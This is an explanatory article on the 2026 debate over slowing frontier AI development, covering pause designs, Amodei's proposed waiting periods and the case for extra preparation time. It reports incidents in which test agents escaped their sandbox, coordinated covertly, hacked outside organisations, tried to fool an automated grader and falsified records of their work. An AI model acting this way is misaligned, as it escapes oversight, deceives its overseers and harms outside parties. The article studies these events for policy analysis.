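# Would a few more years before human-level AI lower the risk of catastrophe? Delay and threshold-based pauses

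## What the claim says and how it arose

Many people who build advanced AI think it could lead to catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, human extinction, or harm on a comparable scale. Some of them also think that the danger depends on how much time people have to prepare, and that slower progress would therefore be safer. The version of this claim at the centre of the current dispute comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

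The claim depends on slowing down yielding extra time and on developers using that time to make AI systems do what people intend. Amodei did not say how much the risk would fall or define "critical levels", which makes the claim hard to test as stated. He called for what he calls pacing rather than a stop. Companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

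### The basic terms

Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, including research on AI itself. Other writers call it AGI (artificial general intelligence), transformative AI or powerful AI, and define it slightly differently. Superintelligence is more capable still. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, described it to a US Senate subcommittee as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

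Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system may follow instructions and do excellent work most of the time, but still pursue the wrong thing when a shortcut appears.

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A threshold pause is a halt that begins when a model crosses such a threshold and lasts until the developer meets set safety conditions. Crossing a threshold does not always lead to a halt. OpenAI, for example, has a level it calls Critical for skill in cyberattacks. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level, and released it after concluding that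 its safeguards were good enough.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. It has already begun in part. Kokotajlo told the senators that AI writes almost all the code at the leading companies, that these companies have started training it to do the rest of the research process, and that he saw about a 50% chance they would succeed by the end of 2028. People now act as managers of AI workers. Once AI does the whole research process, he said, they would be more like the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on AI-written explanations of what is happening. Much of the case for delay depends on this prospect. If progress speeds itself up, a great deal of change may happen in the last few months before the most dangerous systems arrive, and people who study safety at human speed will have little time to react.

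### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about a pause usually mix up three questions. The first is whether researchers could learn enough in an extra year to change the risk of catastrophe. The second is whether a pause would delay human-level AI by that year. Chips and ideas accumulate while training is stopped, so developers might make up the lost ground in one jump when they resume. A less careful rival might also reach human-level AI on the original date. The third is whether anyone could carry out a pause, which would require agreeing on terms and catching cheats despite the large profits and military advantage that developers and governments could gain by continuing.

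A person can consistently say yes to one of these and no to another. Amodei is confident that more time would help but much less confident that governments could agree on a full pause. Evidence about one is also of little use in judging another. An extra year of alignment research could be fruitful whether or not Beijing was willing to sign a treaty.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

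The idea became widely known in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter whose signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The proposed pause was unconditional, meaning that it would start at once, whatever tests of the models showed. None of the leading companies stopped. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, mainly because the models were too weak to teach safety researchers much.

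A second design appeared later in 2023, when Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of company rules that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, urged other developers to write their own. Under such a policy, a developer carries on as normal until a model reaches a threshold for which the safeguards are not ready, and then pauses. This meant companies did not have to stop because of dangers that had not yet appeared. It also left each company to set its own thresholds and judge whether it had reached them.

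In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its own page lists 1,171 signatories, while press accounts put the number at 1,200 or 1,300. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The signatories argued that AI research may soon be largely automated, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country dares to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

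The signatories wanted a working way to slow down, but they did not ask anyone to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes this point, while CBS News blurs it by describing the text as a request for a slowdown. The difference affects how strongly the signatures support a delay, because the signatories disagree about slowing down itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that going slower would give "much-needed time". Danny Sawyer of Google, as The Decoder reported, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, and signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take. More than a thousand insiders endorsed the view that the world lacks the means to slow down and may need them.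 The statement does not show how many of them also believe that an extra year or two would greatly lower the risk.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

An event that same month changed more minds than any letter. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed a break-in carried out through tens of thousands of automated actions. The following Tuesday OpenAI disclosed that its own systems were responsible. It had been testing AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems, and they got out of a test environment that should have had no link to the outside world. Researchers had predicted such incidents for years, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that people had often dismissed the predictions as hypothetical or alarmist.

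OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

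Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had expected something much smaller. In Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says she had wrongly assumed that a few agents broke out separately to look for the answers to their tests. Most of the attackers already had a way to get the answers and wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group learn, and some worked on falsifying the records of what they had done. The publicly known cases of cheating from six months earlier typically involved one agent tampering with a test or peeking at a file. Compared with those cases, Cotra felt that this incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

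That phrase spread widely, often without the explanation Cotra later added. She expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Her six-month forecast doesn't cover a takeover, but she finds it plausible that one could grow out of such an operation as the company, and then governments, came to depend on the compromised systems.

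The investigators' account is probably incomplete. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and let them examine one week of a two-month episode. There were so many logs that they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack, to read them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own internal networks in a separate episode, outside the period the investigators examined.

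Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was small, but he worries about the same conduct in a stronger system. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also refuses to treat the affair as one company's mistake, since Anthropic and Meta had had similar but milder incidents.

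Some readers of Cotra's post were less alarmed. They thought OpenAI's precautions were poor, and one suggested that agents which try very hard to finish a task may come to hide and cooperate without any wish to go rogue. Both points are fair, but better isolation is an engineering job that should take far less than a year, so it can't by itself justify a long delay. The case for a longer delay rests on the agents' conduct, which nobody knows how to fix so easily. The incident also weakened the objection, which sceptics could raise in 2023, that it was unclear what safety researchers would do with more time, since by August 2026 they had a thousand misbehaving agents to study. The incident has little bearing on whether a pause would yield time or whether anyone could organise one.

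### September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his essay four days later. He gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the speed-up he had seen since the summer as AI did more of the work of building its successors.

His rivals agreed with him within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI backed pacing at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Berkowitz counts Musk among those who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, though Musk signed the 2023 letter. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. Altman said OpenAI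 would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do.

They endorsed a general direction. Altman said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Hassabis added that the details needed to be worked out. The firmest promise was Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Altman said OpenAI would also do. Amodei ranked an international pause as the hardest of his proposals to achieve, according to the Associated Press account in the Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

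President Trump rejected the whole idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, recounts that the next day Trump called the warnings a hoax while speaking by telephone to a conference in Los Angeles, where Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was on stage. Huang sided with Trump. He wanted the country to move as fast as it could without releasing unsafe products, and he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that only weeks before, he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so Huang has a stake in the answer, as do the company heads on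 the other side.

Other opponents objected to a slowdown without disputing the size of the risk. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that China would overtake the United States during a moratorium. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks has a point that any company may slow its own work, but he did not address the July signatories' complaint that a company that does so alone falls behind. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment and that European governments ruled out halting AI.

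Amodei also faced criticism from the opposite side. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. In late November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and repeated that he thought a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that a year or two is too little. He argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international deal. Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States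 was serious. They would resume, slowly, only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing ahead.

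## Kinds of delay: pauses, thresholds and speed limits

People who argue about slowing AI down often use the word "pause" for several different policies. Amodei says he opposes a pause and Lifland says he wants one, yet both think a government should be able to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The proposals can differ in what would start the delay, what would end it and what companies would have to stop doing in between.

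### From full speed to a permanent stop

In 2023 Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, drew up a list that still includes most of the options. Full speed, at one end of the list, means that companies build the most capable systems they can and test for safety only when testing doesn't slow them down. Under iterative deployment, companies release a system, watch for harm, and fix or withdraw it when harm appears. Societies treat most new technologies this way, and it works as long as the first harms are small enough to recover from.

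A threshold pause, which Shah called a conditional pause, would take effect only if a model reached a set level of capability. His example was a test of whether an AI system can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without help. A company would have to stop improving its models once one of them could do, say, 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability.

An unconditional temporary pause starts by decree, such as a law that forbids anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Shah pointed out that building a dangerous system takes less computing power over time, so the legal limit would have to keep falling too. He assumed that the amount needed falls each year to about a third of the previous year's level. The pause would eventually end, either because governments replaced it with other rules or because the limit became so low that somebody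 broke it.

A permanent pause would have to cover much more, including new designs, training methods, better chips and even forecasts of what larger models could do. One variant allows a single, closely monitored government project to build safe AI. Shah thought some forms of permanent pause would be the best outcome on the list if the world could achieve them, but he set them aside as unrealistic. Of the rest, he preferred the threshold pause, partly because nobody would have to give up something they are already doing. He was unsure whether an unconditional temporary pause would even be better than iterative deployment, though he granted that such a simple rule is harder to game.

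Pacing isn't on Shah's list, and people use the word in two senses. Amodei uses it for a slowdown that stops short of a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more broadly, as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given country or worldwide. This definition includes a full pause. Someone who endorses "pacing the frontier" may therefore be using the word in either sense.

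Waiting periods are also missing from Shah's list. During a waiting period, a company cannot use its new frontier model to improve later ones, but it can keep studying and selling it. A waiting period starts with every new frontier model, however well the model does in safety tests, and normally ends on a date known in advance, whereas a threshold pause may never start and has no fixed end.

### What has to stop

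Any of these rules can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, releasing it, or using it to build the next one. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had tried all four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed training its next model, delayed the full internal deployment of another, paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a short waiting period. Some proposals would apply before training, including a March 2026 draft bill that would put a moratorium on building new AI data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026).

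| What stops | What can go on | Dangers that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Using, selling and fine-tuning existing models | Misuse and misbehaviour of existing models |
| Using a finished model inside the company | Storing it | Theft |
| Releasing it to the public | All internal use, including AI research | Misbehaviour inside the company, theft, faster self-improvement |
| Using it to build the next model | Release, other internal use, research with older models | Misuse, misbehaviour, theft |

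The most familiar kind of rule requires approval before an AI model is released, much as a drug needs approval before sale. Such a rule can keep a dangerous model away from customers who would misuse it, but it doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally.

Several of the alarming incidents of 2026 happened during testing, which a gate on release would allow to continue. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists them. OpenAI's models got into four services besides Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models reached the internet from outside evaluators' test environments and gained access to real organisations' systems. One of Meta's models hacked another company after someone misconfigured a test. A government might even demand more testing before approving a release.

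Theft is a separate problem. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. Anthropic, in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes weights as a valuable target for attackers, including well-resourced states, and wants developers to guard against their own insiders too. Karnofsky (2023) argued in *We're Not Ready* that training a slightly bigger model adds to the risk even if its owner locks it away, because thieves could spread it widely and other people could later make it more dangerous with better fine-tuning and tools. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

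A ban on releases would also not stop companies from using AI in AI research. A company could obey the ban for a year while its unreleased models helped to build several generations of successors, and outsiders would know less about the most advanced models than they do now. Karnofsky's example of "totally mis-aimed regulation" was restricting the deployment of language models but not their training.

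### Amodei's five principles

The legislation that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would start to apply well before a model is released. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would cover only frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

Amodei's first principle would require a company to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The assessment would cover the model's alignment, the company's ability to monitor it, and security. The second principle would require testing by government agencies, or by outsiders they license, for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Officials could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a defined procedure for these decisions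 so that they don't become arbitrary or secret. The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with roughly an employee's access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports all this but doubts that it would be effective. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks who audits the assessments and who decides whether they are good enough. A company could satisfy the letter of the law with a report that reveals little. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, in addition to the scaling policy it already had.

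The fourth principle is a legal waiting period, which Amodei calls a speed limit. He regards recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. He would therefore bar companies from using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, and safety work would be exempt. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the limit to "a control rod that limits the speed of the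 AI automation loop", a reference to the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would also give human researchers time to examine the new model.

The idea has two weaknesses. First, a company could hand all its research to the model on the 91st day unless the agency had stepped in. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI similarly complains in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that Amodei opposes full self-improvement but would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Second, because of the word "significantly", a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger a wait. Even when Lifland generously assumed that every incremental improvement would count and that the rule would start in January 2027,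 the AI Futures Project's modelling gave a median delay of about two months to AI that could do all AI research, and of three and a half to five months to AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland says that both figures are very uncertain, but he still supports the idea and would make the wait longer.

Amodei's fifth principle is a set of capability thresholds. In September he suggested that governments could pace frontier AI either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities or by blocking models that crossed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. He now prefers thresholds because, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows it down. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds and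 would let a qualified agency set them, such as CAISSI, which already works with Anthropic on testing. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, thinks that thresholds combined with compulsory testing would come close to a licence to train, because an agency could forbid a training run even without an imminent danger.

This is a threshold pause by Shah's definition, although Amodei says he is against pausing. He can hold both positions because the halt would apply to one model at one company, and a company whose safety work kept up would never have to stop. But if no company could show that its safety work had kept up, the rule would stop them all. How much delay the fifth principle would cause therefore depends on numbers that nobody has yet written down. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also quoted by Common Dreams, expect it to fail by stopping too little. Since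 scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, the two fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards, which amounts to a series of threshold pauses. Parekh notes that OpenAI gave the government no role and mentioned no waiting period or means of enforcement.

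### Fourteen days

Anthropic adopted a much shorter delay without waiting for a law. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve the capabilities of later models. Work on safety and security may continue. Amodei called the delay an experiment and a small first step, and conceded that it falls far short of what he recommends for everyone. The company may lengthen it. He thinks even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

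Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, could hardly believe that the wait for each generation of models was only 14 days. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the second essay, he corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Suppose that Anthropic is six generations away from being unable to stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress of any kind happens during each wait. The policy then gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic.

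Lifland's estimates support his view. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland's median estimate is that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four weeks. These milestones differ from Häggström's point of no return, so the figures are not strictly comparable. It makes sense that Lifland's are lower, though, because the wait applies only to the newest model. The company's researchers can keep using the previous one, so each wait delays progress by less than its full length.

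The claim that started this debate was about an extra year or two. Anthropic would need 26 waits of 14 days to gain one year. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add up to 360 to 540 days over six generations. Both calculations assume that all progress stops during each wait, but Lifland's modelling suggests that most of it would continue.

Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's wait is easier to defend as an inspection than as a delay. Staff get two weeks to find out what they have built before it starts to shape its successor, and Lifland sees some value in practising the technique. The benefit depends on what the company does if staff find something bad just before the two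 weeks end.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest proposal before the US Congress is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban superintelligence and impose an unconditional temporary pause on all AI just below that level.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe superintelligence in two ways that don't quite agree. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, includes any system that has, or could easily be modified to have, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this would outlaw human-level AI. Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by requiring that a system exceed human performance across most domains. Both texts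 also cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

The temporary pause on developing advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a review process. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would end when the department was ready, even if nobody had shown that the next models were safe. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life, supervise the removal of abilities such as evading a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place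 of humans, a practice that Amodei would restrain with a speed limit.

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The authorities could dissolve a company and cancel its charter, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Sanders and Casar would also make it US policy to seek similar bans abroad through treaties and export controls.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, joined a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The Sanders and Casar ban does not include conditions for ending it.

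Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) mainly objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to outlaw. This is a fair point about the drafting. Sanders's office justified the bill with incidents in which existing models escaped their controls and broke into other computers, and the new department would have to ensure that dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, are removed. The phrase "match or exceed" in the sponsors' summary makes the problem worse, since the best models of 2026 arguably match people at a broad range of tasks. The sponsors might reply that they intend the bill to cover some of today's systems. When they unveiled it, the bill had a poor chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

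### Hard cases

The word "pause" can describe quite different policies, as Karnofsky's discussion of "partial pauses" shows. In 2023 he wanted the whole world to stop making AI generally more capable, including through hardware for large training runs and any research on algorithms that could contribute much. The pause would end once it was clear how to go some way further at negligible risk, and resume before the risk became more than negligible. He thought a series of these pauses might last for decades. He didn't expect to get this, so he considered two weaker versions.

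Karnofsky considered two possible pauses. The first was a moratorium, passed by Congress with broad public support, on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day. Its implicit aim would be to last until scientists could put convincing bounds on the risk. He called this probably good, even if enforcement was weak at first, no other country had joined, and chips and algorithms kept improving. He called the second bad. It was a pause on scaling by executive order, with spotty enforcement, that the next president from the other party would probably cancel.

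Karnofsky's verdicts on the two pauses differ because of how long people expect each to last and what they expect to happen during it. Scope can't explain the difference, since the two cover nearly the same things and neither restricts chips or algorithms. He hoped an act of Congress would show the rest of the world how serious the danger was, and so encourage work on enforcement and protective measures. An order that everyone expects to lapse gives companies little reason to do anything except prepare for its end, and he feared that after such a limited pause, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused. He held both opinions with little confidence.

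A company might pause its large training runs while its researchers keep looking for better algorithms. That company has paused in the sense of the 2023 letter, which called for a stop to training beyond GPT-4. But it may have delayed very little under the AI Futures Project's definition, which depends on when a given capability arrives. Researchers can test ideas in small experiments, use them to improve existing models, and apply the rest to the large run when it starts. Anthropic paused in this way when it postponed its next model by at least six weeks. Small-scale research continued, as Mynavi News reports, and Lifland puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Such a pause does leave one fewer powerful model to steal while it lasts. A rule meant to delay capabilities, however, has to cover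 small experiments too. The limit on research computing that Amodei decided against could do that, and Lifland still prefers it.

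## The argument that extra years lower the risk

Amodei concluded that an extra year or two would greatly lower the risk, but he did not set out the steps. The full argument has four premises.

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on how well prepared people are when human-level AI arrives.
2. Some of that preparation takes calendar time, which extra money and staff can't replace.
3. If developers and governments gained time, they would spend it on preparing.
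4. Delay removes more risk than it adds.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. The last covers any harm from the delay itself, such as a jump in capability when a pause ends, a less careful rival taking the lead, or deaths that AI could have prevented. The following sections examine this last premise.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, sets out the basic reasoning in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Before each new generation of AI, people have to learn enough to be confident that it won't destroy them, and if they run out of time at any of these stages, they fail. He complains that many opponents of slowing down never address this logic. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, and still refuse to slow down, then for those cases "our plan is to die". This is a good reply to anyone who rules out a delay whatever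 the evidence turns out to be, but it doesn't establish how likely those cases are or how much time would be enough.

### Whether preparation changes the outcome

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky estimated a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something broadly similar, if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and without changing their approach much. He also thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI able to transform the world would arrive within a few years, and that if it did, people could not realistically have enough protection in place.

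His range is so wide that we can learn little from it except that he thought the risk was above 10%. It is also an estimate of how large the danger is, whereas the argument for delay depends on how quickly the danger shrinks as people prepare. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects another year to halve it has a better reason to wait than someone who puts it at 90% and expects another year to change nothing.

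Amodei argues for the premise more directly. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on what people do. When he entered the field, he recalls, people instead talked about building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer has built and tested. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. People can improve all of these, and Amodei believes that with the right choices they can make the risks very small.

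That is a convincing case that choices matter, but a company could make bad choices for ten extra years. Extra time helps only if people don't yet know how to do some of the things on Amodei's list. The clearest example is looking inside models, since people can see only part of what happens there with current methods.

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that people must be ready when human-level AI arrives, because the systems that could take over the world would probably be more capable than it. If several years separate human-level AI from systems far beyond it, people will first face milder forms of the dangers. Bad behaviour that testers miss will do some damage in the real world long before it can do irreversible damage, and researchers will have realistic systems to study and human-level AIs to help them. Most preparation would then happen during those years, whether or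 not anyone had delayed the arrival of human-level AI.

The strength of this objection depends on the length of the interval. If AI takes over AI research and the interval shrinks to a few months, people may not have time to notice a problem, try a remedy and see whether it still works on the next generation. The July 2026 incident gives some support to each side. Agents did something alarming while they were still too weak to do much harm, which is what the sceptic predicts. But Cotra forecasts that agents could run a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, which would leave very little time to act on the warning.

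### Work that takes years

Karnofsky's examples in *We're Not Ready* are security and alignment. He thought good enough information security could take years to build. A company can hire engineers quickly, but they still have to rebuild its systems and then test whether skilled attackers can get in. He gave no date for alignment because he thought the field was so young, and so in need of breakthroughs, that even decades of hard work "might or might not be enough".

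Some research may also need long stretches of thought by one person. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* accepts that many alignment problems get easier with more researchers or more realistic AI systems to test, but argues that others require someone to connect many ideas, which seems to have taken decades in the past. At present, developers mostly find a fault, try an obvious repair and see how it does on the next model. The essay warns that this method will fail once AI rapidly improves itself, because a safeguard that works on the next generation may not work ten generations later. The historical claim is loose, and it would be easy to find ideas that came quickly. Still, adding researchers lets more experiments run at once, but it helps less when each idea depends on earlier ones.

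One objection is that AI could do the thinking. If a company can run thousands of AI researchers nonstop at many times human speed, they might do decades of thinking in months. An extra year before human-level AI would then be worth much less than the first month after it. Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and he considers automating their work one of the most important things anyone could do. But he adds that even if AIs do almost all of the work, the result will still depend on how much time they have.

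Two things limit how much AI labour can speed up safety research. Experiments that involve training a model take as long as the training does. People also have to decide whether to believe the results. A misaligned AI researcher could produce work that is persuasive but wrong, and people might find the errors hard to spot in a subject they don't understand well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool an automated grader, so such agents should not be trusted to grade their own safety work.

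Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario for how the United States might handle AI well. The United States and China would jointly stop at AIs about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, then spend roughly ten years using them to solve alignment. Operators would not trust these AIs at first. They would keep them in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did and human monitors would investigate anything suspicious. Early research would aim only at getting the AIs to do honest alignment work instead of faking it. After that, the AIs could put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. The ten-year figure is a judgement by forecasters about a future they would like to see, so it is weak evidence of how long alignment takes. It does show that people who expect an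 enormous supply of AI labour can still want a decade.

Another objection is that safety researchers can't get far without newer models. *We're Not Ready* mentions people who favour continued scaling because much alignment research goes better with more advanced systems. Amodei thinks the objection was right in 2023, and compares studying the alignment of that period's models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Karnofsky thought at the time that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the best models. The dispute matters less now that Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Even if companies held general capability where it is during a delay, researchers could keep gaining experience by studying the problems that appear as customers find new uses for existing models.

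### What people would do with the time

Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen their safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities. Operational work would fix weaknesses in monitoring, data handling, training environments and sandboxes (sealed-off places where companies test models). Alignment research would aim to keep models safe as they become more capable, and interpretability research would explain what goes on inside them. The last priority is better testing, because powerful models may evade current tests.

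An extra year would help some kinds of safety work more than others. Building a better sandbox should take much less than a year, but nobody knows how long it will take to understand the internal workings of a large model, so a year might bring a great advance or almost nothing. A year would also help little with testing if models learn to recognise tests faster than researchers can design new ones.

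Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run gives a small indication of what a company does with extra time. According to Diario TI, dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, including people who had led work on capabilities. The Straits Times reports that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how many of the problems were serious, and fixing them doesn't show whether the company's models are aligned.

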